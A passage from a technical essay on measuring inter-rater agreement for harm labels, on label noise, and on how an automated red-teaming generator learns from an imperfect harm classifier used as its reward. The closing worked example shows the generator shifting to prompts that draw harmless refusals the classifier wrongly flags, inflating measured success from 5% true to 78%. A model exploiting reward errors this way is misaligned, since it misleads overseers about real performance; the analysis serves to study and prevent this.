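| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

As prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78 while positive agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.17. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the *B-statistic*. It divides the sum of the squared counts of agreement by the sum, over the labels, of the product of the two raters' totals. Like AC1, B can be high when raters agree poorly on harmful outputs. At 5% prevalence it is 0.78, because squaring gives the 770 shared passes far more weight than the 50 shared flags.

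Positive agreement has its own drawback because it does not correct for chance. Two raters who each flagged 14% of outputs at random would have a positive agreement of 0.14, so the 0.36 is better than it first appears. Correcting it for chance gives (0.36 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.25, which equals kappa. Applying the same correction to the negative agreement of 0.90 also gives 0.25. At equal flagging rates, kappa therefore measures how far raters exceed chance on either label, and readers can use the two separate agreements to see which label is doubtful.

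### Is the low kappa an artefact?

Gwet attributes the low kappas to a fault in the coefficient. Kappa's chance term uses all the ratings, as though any of them might have been a guess, and Gwet rejects that premise. The example above shows the appeal of this view. In Gwet's model, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 knows the right answer for 80% of outputs and tosses a coin for the other 20%. Both raters know the answer for 64% of outputs, and they agree by luck on another 18%. Removing the lucky agreements leaves 82% of outputs, and the raters agree on 0.64 / 0.82 = 0.78 of these, whatever the prevalence. At 5% prevalence, AC1 is 0.76, close to that target, while kappa is 0.25.

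Others have taken up the recommendation. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, found that AC1 never fell below 0.75 while kappa ranged from 0 to 1. For example, two clinicians disagreed about whether one of eight patients had avoidant personality disorder and agreed that the other seven did not, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.86. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) goes further and suggests that AC1 might always be appropriate.

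Kraemer accepts a low kappa as evidence of low reliability, meaning that raters cannot easily tell the members of a particular population apart. Reliability can be low because the raters are poor or because the members differ little. Raters with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate reach a kappa of 0.448 at 5% prevalence. Few medical tests are more accurate than that, so Kraemer says this kappa may be close to the best achievable and reflects low prevalence rather than error. Researchers still have to compensate for the unreliability with larger samples or repeated observations. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) compare the two positions in *Measuring agreement among several raters* and quote a later paper in which Kraemer and colleagues say that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a homogeneous population.

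Gwet and Kraemer agree that good raters can produce a low kappa, but Gwet asks how often raters recognise the right answer, while Kraemer asks how much one label reveals about an item in the set at hand. Gwet's question is the useful one for a team deciding whether to retrain its raters. J is 0.8 in every row of the table above, so a manager would be wrong to blame the raters for a kappa of 0.07.

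A reward signal is different because the generator earns reward from flags. At 5% prevalence, each rater in the example flags 140 outputs in 1,000, of which 95 are harmless, and the other rater confirms only 36% of the flags. The AC1 of 0.76 does not reveal this problem, and two raters who each flagged 14% of outputs at random would still score 0.68. Gwet could fairly reply that AC1 corrects for guessing by coin toss, which is different from flagging 14% of outputs at random. But a classifier trained on those random labels would learn nothing about harm.

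Gwet's and Zec's own examples show the same gap. In Gwet's table of 125 people, two raters agree 94% of the time, but the usual coefficients are slightly negative. Gwet considers the raters' reliability obviously high, although one rater put five people in the rare category, the other put two there, and they never chose the same person. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators record whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 48 trials, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator chose "community" for four trials, another for six and the third for none. Only nine trials got that label from anyone, so the first two evaluators agreed on it for just one trial. If "community" were "harmful", AC1 would be 0.88 even though two raters had agreed on only one harmful output.

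So when harm is rare, kappa and positive agreement are better guides to a reward's reliability than AC1. When harm is common, kappa can be just as low for a different reason. At 95% prevalence it is again 0.25, but the second rater confirms 90% of the first rater's flags, and the passes are doubtful instead. Both raters flag 86% of outputs, so if they flagged at random they would still confirm 86% of each other's flags. Only positive and negative agreement, reported separately, distinguish this case from the one where harm is rare.

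Kraemer's remedy of repeated observation also takes many more ratings when harm is rare. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability of the average label to at least 0.75 takes two raters per output at 50% prevalence and nine at 5%. A team could avoid some of the extra ratings by sending only doubtful items, such as those that at least one rater has flagged, for further rating.

### How recent safety datasets handled lopsided labels

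Recent AI safety researchers often encounter the paradox and interpret it in opposite ways. *AdversaBench* (2026), an automated red-teaming benchmark, describes attacks on a weak target model as an extreme case of it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from an effect of skewed labels. By contrast, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats low kappa as a correction to misleadingly high agreement between language-model evaluators.

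Kappa is uninformative when one rater gives every item the same verdict. If the other rater varies at all, kappa is 0 however often the two agree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two people checked a language model's labels for Reddit posts about AI harms, and kappa was exactly 0 on some tasks for this reason.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, found the paradox on a larger scale. They had five language models label 6,675 malicious prompts from eight existing collections as requests for either working code or knowledge. The raters were models, and they labeled the type of request instead of harm, but the same statistics apply. Kappa was 0.77 overall. In four collections, more than 99% of the majority labels were "code". In these four, average agreement between models ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, while kappa ranged from −0.08 to −0.01. Young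 and Moody marked those kappas as uninformative and used agreement as the measure of reliability.

They were right not to treat the negative kappas as evidence of bad judges, but high agreement doesn't show that the judges were good either. In RedCode, the collection with the lowest agreement, the judges unanimously labeled 100 of the 160 prompts as requests for code, and a single judge chose "knowledge" on each of the other 60. Two judges who each chose "knowledge" at random 7.5% of the time, the same rate as the real judges, would have agreed on 86% of prompts, slightly more than the real judges did. The votes support the claim that RedCode consists of requests for code, but they don't show that the judges could have found an exception if there had been one. Three collections that contain both kinds of request provide better evidence of that ability, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.91.

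*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is closer to harm rating. It tested how language models reply to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. To check the automated judges, three clinicians decided whether replies met written criteria, making 2,908 judgments in all. Kappa was 0.64 overall but far lower for some kinds of criterion. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a second clinician would repeat the rarer verdict, calculated with the formula from the DSM-5 trials.

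| Criterion | Share met | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Second clinician repeats the rarer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalates the crisis | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Identifies the distress | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Suggests nothing harmful | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Does not moralise | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.3 |

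Rein and colleagues argue that kappa alone would be misleading. Kappa is lowest for moralising and disclaimers, even though these are among the criteria raters agree on most. Raters agree least on identifying distress, where the instructions didn't say whether a reply must name the distress or could just act on it. It makes sense to rewrite those instructions first, based on AC1 and raw agreement.

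The last column shows that when one clinician said a reply moralised, another would agree only about 30% of the time, so the AC1 of 0.83 should not reassure a team training a classifier to catch such replies. For harmful suggestions, the label closest to red teaming, a second clinician would confirm about half of the adverse verdicts. Prevalence explains why kappa is low for these criteria, but it does not make the rare verdicts dependable.

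The same clinicians also rated 492 turns in the conversations for safety and for whether the reply was fit to send. Kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, and Rein and colleagues withdrew the labels. They do not say how many turns the clinicians considered unsafe or unfit, so a reader cannot tell whether prevalence also affected kappa here. By the formula above, raters with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would produce a kappa of 0.05 if about four of the 492 turns were truly unfit to send. Either almost no turns were unfit, or the clinicians could not agree on which ones were. In both cases the labels could not serve their purpose of showing where a conversation went wrong, so withdrawing them was right.

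### When the generator changes the prevalence

Unlike in a fixed dataset, the prevalence of harmful replies can change as a generator trains. The measured rate rose from 3.7% to 42.3% for Perez and colleagues. If the true rate rose by the same amount and the example raters labelled a random sample at each stage, kappa would rise from 0.20 to 0.63 even though the raters hadn't changed. At a true rate of 98%, which is the measured rate for Lee and colleagues' baseline, kappa would fall to 0.12.

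Kappa can rise while raters get worse. Suppose the share of harmful outputs rises from 5% to 50% while the generator finds more confusing material, so that raters' sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and their false positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.36, but raw agreement falls from 82% to 68%, which makes it the better warning in this case.

A team can check whether its raters change during training by mixing a fixed set of outputs into every batch, without telling the raters which they are. If kappa changes on new outputs but not on the fixed set, the outputs have changed and the raters probably have not. The new outputs may be harmful more or less often, or they may be harder to judge. The team can distinguish these possibilities by measuring the raters' sensitivity and false positive rate against the reference standard at each stage, because neither depends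 on prevalence as long as the harmful and harmless outputs are of the same kinds as before.

### What to report

The counts behind the coefficient are the most useful thing a team can publish: how many outputs both raters flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many both passed. With more than two raters, the team can instead report how many outputs received no flags, one flag, two flags, and so on. Readers can use these counts to calculate any of these coefficients and to see when two raters rarely flagged the same output. Teams should report the counts separately for each harm category and each stage of training.

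Along with kappa, the report should include positive and negative agreement and the share of outputs each rater flagged. A large gap between those shares suggests that the raters have different thresholds. Adding AC1 does no harm, but it should appear beside the value that raters would get by flagging at random at the same rates. Readers also need to know how the team chose the outputs, because a kappa from a deliberately balanced set does not apply to a generator's raw output.

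A team cannot convert kappa from one prevalence to another without more information. The example raters have a kappa of 0.64 on a balanced set. A more cautious pair, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a false positive rate of 0.02, would have nearly the same kappa on that set, 0.66. At 5% prevalence, however, the cautious pair's kappa would be 0.54 and the example raters' would be 0.25. A team that plans to use its labels for a reward should therefore estimate the false positive rate directly, by having raters label a large sample of outputs that are harmless by the reference standard.

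## Separating rater error from real disagreement before training the classifier

A rater's false positive rate measures how often that rater flags harmless text, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or pressing the wrong key, from careful judgments made under a stricter standard than the team's. Random mistakes mostly slow the classifier's learning, while a stricter standard teaches it a different rule, which more labels from the same raters only reinforce.

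### How far raters agree on harm

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) presents 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers wrote against Anthropic's language models. For a random sample of 1,000, three reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how well the attacker had succeeded in making the model "say something bad". Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 when the attacker's own rating was included as a fourth. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. The researchers chose not to define harm, so these figures partly reflect differences in how people define it.

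A written policy doesn't necessarily produce better agreement. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had two raters judge whether a model had broken a particular rule in each of 8,360 red-teaming dialogues. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes or no. The raters' written reasons show that many of them read the policy differently. Some thought that a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule and others didn't. Some blamed the attacker when a model gave in only after a long manipulation. Raters from the group under attack also flagged more of the hate-speech dialogues than other raters did (50% against 41%). For stereotypes the difference was smaller (44% against 41%) and could be chance.

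The third dataset is more directly relevant because a RoBERTa classifier trained on it provided the reward for Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven generator. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had 20 trained annotators write and label 41,255 entries over four rounds, trying each time to fool the current hate-speech classifier. Agreement (alpha) was 0.815 in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth; they report none for the first. The second round contained many formulaic or unrealistic sentences. In later rounds, the annotators adapted material from real hateful sites and more of the hate was implicit, so the lower figures are a better guide to agreement on realistic text.

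Even those figures are hard to interpret. Raters saw each entry's existing label and marked it correct or incorrect, which probably raised agreement. But only entries that had fooled the classifier went to several raters, and those entries are probably harder than average to label. The project also trained its classifiers on 11 older public datasets, and agreement on such data can be lower still. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an alpha of 0.5 for Wikipedia comments and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for tweets.

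### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered problems from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, at three levels of severity. After a 90-minute session in which they practised with the rubric and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists rated every answer on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

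The study reports two statistics. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, and the rest comes from the raters. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has the same scale as kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the answers. Alpha is negative when the observed disagreement is greater than the expected disagreement.

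| Scale | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Average of three raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
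| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The researchers used a convention in which reliability below 0.40 is poor, so no scale was reliable with one rater. Both harm scales were among the least reliable.

Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the answers in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They differ every time, but shuffling the ratings would pair a 4 with a 2 only about half the time, so observed disagreement is about twice the expected amount and alpha is about −1. Something similar happened on the boundaries scale, which covers how clearly an answer states the model's limits and advises professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2.

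In interviews afterwards, psychiatrist C said that an answer earned a high boundaries score only if it stated outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The difference followed from their wider views of the task. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B worried more about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat. C stressed culture and how little a model knows about the person it is answering. Each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical outlook, and none was careless.

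Raters disagreed most on topics where mistakes would be most dangerous. Ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm.

C also gave the highest scores on the two harm scales. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger, but that is doubtful because a 5 in their printed rubric means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C would have seen the least danger. The boundaries result doesn't depend on how these scores are interpreted.

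The panel also had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. That is enough to show that experts sometimes disagree this much, which is all the researchers claim, but not to show how often they do. The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and found opinion almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). An informal poll is weak evidence, but this one makes it less likely that the original three were unusual.

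### Asking the same rater twice

Interviews are slow, and a team can learn much of the same thing by mixing some repeated items into each rater's work. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used this approach on the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, which contains about 100,000 repeat ratings. If a rater departs from their own usual label with probability p, two of their ratings of the same item will differ with probability:

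r = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose a rater who labels the same item twice gives different labels with probability r. Two raters who share a standard and make errors independently at the same rate would also disagree with probability r. Disagreement above r therefore suggests that the raters are applying different standards.

For comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a slip rate p of about 0.18 per rating. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time on a comment with a 60–40 split, so slips alone would explain roughly three fifths of the disagreement. After correcting for slips, the share of raters who consistently call the comment toxic is (0.60 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 65%, which leaves roughly a third who would consistently call it acceptable.

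Asking raters to label the same items twice can mislead in two ways. Raters who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are. A rater who misreads the policy the same way every time looks like someone with a different standard. Written reasons, like those Weidinger and colleagues collected, help distinguish a misreading from a difference of opinion.

### What a classifier learns from each kind of noise

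*Label noise* is the difference between the training labels and the reference standard. Its effect depends more on which texts it occurs in than on how much of it there is.

Let η(x) be the share of texts like x that are harmful by the reference standard, and let η̃(x) be the share that raters label harmful. If raters have sensitivity s and false positive rate f on every kind of text, then:

η̃(x) = f + J · η(x)

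where J is Youden's J, or s − f. A classifier with enough data learns η̃ instead of η. This invented example shows what it would learn from three sets of raters:

| Kind of text | Harmful by the reference standard | Raters slip on 20% of all texts | Raters miss 40% of harm, wrongly flag 2% | Raters flag 70% of refusals that name a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working weapon instructions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
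| Ambiguous answers | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Refusals that name a weapon | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Raters' slips do the least harm when they occur at a constant rate. They move the scores towards 0.5, but each text stays on the same side of it. The classifier's verdicts therefore don't change, although it needs more examples to reach them.

When raters miss harm more often than they flag harmless answers, ambiguous answers get a predicted probability of harm below 0.5, and the classifier passes them even though most are harmful. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that this kind of noise only moves the threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 in effect requires the true probability of harm, η, to exceed (0.5 − f) / J, where f is the rate at which raters flag harmless answers and J is the rate at which they catch harmful ones, minus f. Here that is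 0.48 / 0.58, or 0.83. Lowering the cut-off to f + J/2, or 0.31, corrects the error, as does giving missed harm more weight during training. With corrections of this kind, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on synthetic data after flipping 40% of the labels. A team can make these corrections without finding individual mistakes, as long as it knows the raters' error rates or tunes for them.

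Errors that depend on content are much worse. In the last column, harmless refusals score higher than ambiguous answers, so any threshold high enough to pass the refusals also passes the ambiguous answers. More labels don't help, because they only bring the classifier's estimate for the refusals closer to 0.70.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the damage with *relative signal strength*. For yes-or-no labels this is (η̃ − 0.5) / (η − 0.5), or zero if that is negative. It is 0.6 for every text in the constant-slip column and zero for the refusals in the last column. If a share ε of the texts have little or no signal, then in the worst case any method trained only on the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 above that of the best possible classifier. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an error rate at most ε above it, plus a term that shrinks as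 data grows. If 10% of texts are like the refusals, a better algorithm can therefore reduce the error rate by at most five percentage points. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly conclude that noisy labels are not enough without some clean labels or strong assumptions.

Content-dependent noise is less harmful if raters are right more often than not on every kind of text. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, in this case, a method that learns the best verdicts as judged by the noisy labels also learns the best verdicts as judged by the reference standard. This guarantee covers the classifier's verdicts but not its scores. If raters miss 40% of sarcastic abuse and no plain abuse, a classifier scores sarcastic abuse at 0.6 and plain abuse at 1.0, though both are equally harmful.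 A reward uses the score itself, so it can be wrong even when every verdict is correct.

Structured disagreement usually produces this third kind of noise. Raters with different standards tend to agree on plain threats and refusals but disagree on particular kinds of text, such as fiction or indirect stereotypes. A team should therefore use its limited reference labels on a sample from each kind of text, since an average error rate over all texts could hide the one kind that most raters get wrong.

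### What a majority vote records

The usual way to clean labels is to collect three and keep the majority. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three mediocre labels thus give one that is right about 90% of the time, and five give 94%.

Now suppose two of the three raters share a standard and always give the same label. The majority label is then always theirs, which is right 80% of the time, and paying for the third rating never changes it. If their shared standard treats all fiction as harmless, every harmful story gets the wrong label.

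Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this. Suppose two thirds of a large pool of raters consider harmful fiction acceptable. A random panel of three will label such a story harmless by majority vote 74% of the time, and a panel of nine will 86% of the time. If the reference standard counts the story as harmful, the larger panel's labels would be more consistent but less often right.

Averaging scores causes a similar problem. If psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3, which in the psychiatrists' rubric describes a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". Neither psychiatrist thought a 3 was right, and the answer may contain no disclaimer.

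### When high accuracy hides disagreement

Researchers usually test a classifier against majority labels as well, which treats everyone in the minority as mistaken. Gordon and colleagues measured how much this inflates a toxicity classifier's *area under the ROC curve*, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A popular model for the Jigsaw data scored 0.973 against majority labels, but 0.726 against individual raters' opinions with estimated slips removed. Its recall, or sensitivity, fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

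Hardly any of that gap came from the model, since an ideal classifier that always predicted the majority label would have scored only 0.734. Under the same procedure, an ideal classifier would have 99.7% accuracy at choosing between meanings of a word and 91% at recognising objects in small pictures. The toxicity figure depends on how one estimates raters' slips, and another method gave 0.806. A classifier that predicted what share of people object to a comment could rank comments better than one that predicted only the majority label, so the toxicity figure isn't quite the ceiling that Gordon and colleagues describe.

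Errors in the test labels can also make measured accuracy too high or too low. Suppose the majority labels are wrong for one kind of text that makes up 10% of a test set. A classifier that is right on 95% of every kind of text will match only 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%, of the labels. A classifier that has copied the raters' mistake and is right on everything else will match 100% of them, though its true accuracy is 90%, so a team that used this test to choose between the two would pick the worse one.

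Using different raters for training and testing is a partial defence. Vidgen and colleagues found that their models did substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work wasn't in the training data, and from then on they drew about half of each test set from such annotators. The annotators also wrote the entries, so the drop may reflect unfamiliar writing as much as unfamiliar labelling standards. New raters from the same pool can also share the old raters' standard, and the test would then still not reveal the error.

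### Choosing a remedy

Discarding items on which raters disagree removes the hardest examples from training, although the classifier will still have to label them in use. It may also leave little data. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement.

**A tighter definition** works if raters disagree because the instructions are vague, and if they will follow better ones. The boundaries scale is a plausible case. Its rubric combined a statement of the model's role with a recommendation of professional care, so an answer that only recommended care fitted no level well. Asking about each separately would probably have brought A and C closer together. They would still have disagreed about whether an AI must always identify itself, but that is a policy decision the team can make and write down. However, Gordon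 and colleagues cite a hate-speech study in which giving raters a definition did little to improve agreement.

**Adjudication** gives disputed items to another person, usually a more senior one, on the assumption that there is a right answer and the adjudicator is more likely to find it. Weidinger and colleagues showed a third rater both of the original raters' reasons, and the adjudicators typically weighed the two arguments instead of picking a side. But they saw a dialogue only if the first two ratings were at least two steps apart. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are one step apart, so some disputes about the basic verdict never reached an adjudicator. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have helped their psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. A team can check whether adjudication helps by giving a sample of disputes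 to two adjudicators separately. If the two disagree as often as the original raters did, adjudication is only replacing one person's standard with another's.

**Dawid–Skene models**, introduced in 1979, estimate how accurate each rater is without any reference labels. They start from the majority vote and calculate each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate against it. They then recalculate how likely each item is to be harmful, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose half of all items are harmful, one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time. If the first rater flags an item and the others pass it, the odds that it is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1. The model would therefore classify the item as harmful, while a majority vote would pass it.

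The model assumes that every item has one true label, that raters err independently, and that their error rates don't vary with content. Structured disagreement violates all three assumptions. If two of three raters share a standard, the model treats their frequent agreement as evidence of accuracy and lowers its accuracy estimate for the third. It then gives the majority's standard more weight than a simple vote would, and its estimates of each rater's accuracy still look precise.

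**Soft labels** preserve disagreement between raters. If three of five raters flag a text, the classifier trains towards 0.6 instead of 1. *Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia et al., 2023) treats the whole distribution of opinion as the ground truth, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites earlier findings that capturing disagreement can improve a model's performance and calibration. The approach assumes that the raters represent the people whose opinions should count, and that rating errors are rare or the team has corrected for them. If each rater errs 20% of the time, a text that they all consider harmful will get a label of 0.8 on average.

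Gordon and colleagues object that a platform must eventually decide whether to remove a comment, so predicting perfectly how raters split doesn't settle what to do. This objection applies fully to a judge that has to count successes, but less to a reward, which can be any number. Soft labels are also ambiguous, since a score of 0.6 may come from a mildly rude text that most people dislike or from a dangerous one that 40% of raters failed to recognise.

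**Modelling separate standards** avoids mixing them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each rater would label a text. Developers then choose the make-up of a "jury", and the classifier gives that jury's predicted verdict. A simpler version trains one classifier per standard, such as one that flags harmful fiction and one that doesn't. Both methods need raters with stable standards and enough labels from each rater. They also need the right groups. Demographic groups are convenient, but grouping raters by how they label may work better, because the nine-point gap on hate speech in *STAR* is small compared with the variety of reasons raters gave.

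Some texts will remain doubtful whatever the team does. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts both whether a text is toxic and how much raters will disagree about it. A red team could use the predicted disagreement to decide which outputs people should read.

These remedies suit different causes of disagreement, so it makes sense to start with repeat ratings and written reasons. If raters often contradict themselves, extra ratings and a Dawid–Skene model are worth using. If they are consistent but read the policy differently, the team should rewrite the policy first. Modelling separate standards is worth the effort only if raters still disagree once the policy is clear.

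### When no single reference standard exists

Outside evidence can supply a reference standard for some questions, such as whether a set of instructions would work. For others, a team can set the standard itself, for example by ruling that fiction counts. But sometimes careful raters understand the same policy, judge consistently and give good reasons, yet still disagree, and no outside evidence could settle the question. In principle, a team could follow users for months to see which answers helped, but raters judging a single answer don't have that information, and the same answer may help one person and harm another.

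In that situation, a classifier has a separate sensitivity and false positive rate for each standard. Suppose a red-teaming study counted a boundaries score of 2 or below as a failure by the target model. On the same 360 answers, the failure rate would be at least 92% by C's ratings and zero by A's, and the average of the two would describe neither standard. A team in this position has to decide whose standard the reward will follow before it trains the classifier, and any accuracy it later reports will hold only for that standard.

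## Predicting what the generator learns from an unreliable reward

Once a team has chosen a reference standard, it can predict what a generator will learn from a classifier that departs from that standard. The prediction needs three numbers for each prompt:

- h, the chance that the target's answer is harmful by the reference standard
- s, the classifier's sensitivity on answers to that prompt
- f, its false positive rate on answers to that prompt

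A harmful answer earns reward with probability s and a harmless one with probability f, so the average has the same form as the formula for noisy labels:

expected reward = hs + (1 − h)f = f + (s − f)h = f + Jh

If a prompt draws a harmful answer 30% of the time, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on the answers to that prompt, the expected reward is 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.30 = 0.275. The same formula works for a classifier that returns a probability, with its average scores on harmful and harmless answers replacing the sensitivity and false positive rate.

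Researchers can rarely observe h while training, so they see the reward without knowing how much of it comes from errors.

### When errors are the same for every prompt

If s and f don't vary between prompts, f adds the same amount to every reward and J shrinks the differences between rewards. When J is above 0, a more harmful prompt still gets a higher reward than a less harmful one, so the generator learns the right ranking from a weaker signal. When J is 0, every prompt gets the same reward, f, and the generator has nothing to learn from. When J is below 0, the ranking reverses and the least harmful prompts get the highest rewards.

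In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the same predictions on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic checker rewards a language model for correct answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipped the results of the tests that checked the programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

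| J | False positive rate | Share of correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that every run with J above 0 eventually reaches the same accuracy, and that a run with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as one with a perfect checker. The runs support the predicted direction of learning, but they stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

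A penalty for drifting from the starting model changes this prediction, because the best generator then reweights prompts by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With constant errors, f cancels and leaves exp(Jh/β), which is what a perfect classifier would produce with a penalty of β/J. A classifier with J = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and longer training doesn't remove this effect. Rad and colleagues trained without a penalty, but according to their analysis, adding one also holds the model at an intermediate point that depends on J. A team could compensate by lowering β, but that is dangerous if the errors aren't constant.

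### When errors vary between prompts

The next example is invented. A generator starts with three families of prompts, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful answers to each.

| Family | Share at start | True harm, h | False positive rate, f | J | Expected reward, f + Jh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| B | 9% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.440 |
| C | 1% | 0.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.900 |

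Family C might consist of prompts that draw refusals mentioning a weapon. The answers are harmless, but the classifier flags nine in ten of them. At the start this hardly matters:

measured success = 0.90 × 0.275 + 0.09 × 0.440 + 0.01 × 0.900 = 0.296

true success = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.279

precision = 0.80 × 0.279 / 0.296 = 0.75

Measured success is 30% and true success is 28%. Across all starting prompts combined, the false positive rate is 0.10 and J is 0.70, which looks fairly good.

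Now train the generator to the optimum of the penalised objective, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves is unique. With β = 0.1:

| Family | Share at start × exp(reward / 0.1) | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 15.6 | 14.1 | 13.7% |
| B | 0.09 × 81.5 | 7.3 | 7.2% |
| C | 0.01 × 8,103 | 81.0 | 79.1% |

measured success = 0.137 × 0.275 + 0.072 × 0.440 + 0.791 × 0.900 = 0.78

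true success = 0.137 × 0.30 + 0.072 × 0.10 = 0.05

precision = 0.80 × 0.048 / 0.78 = 0.05

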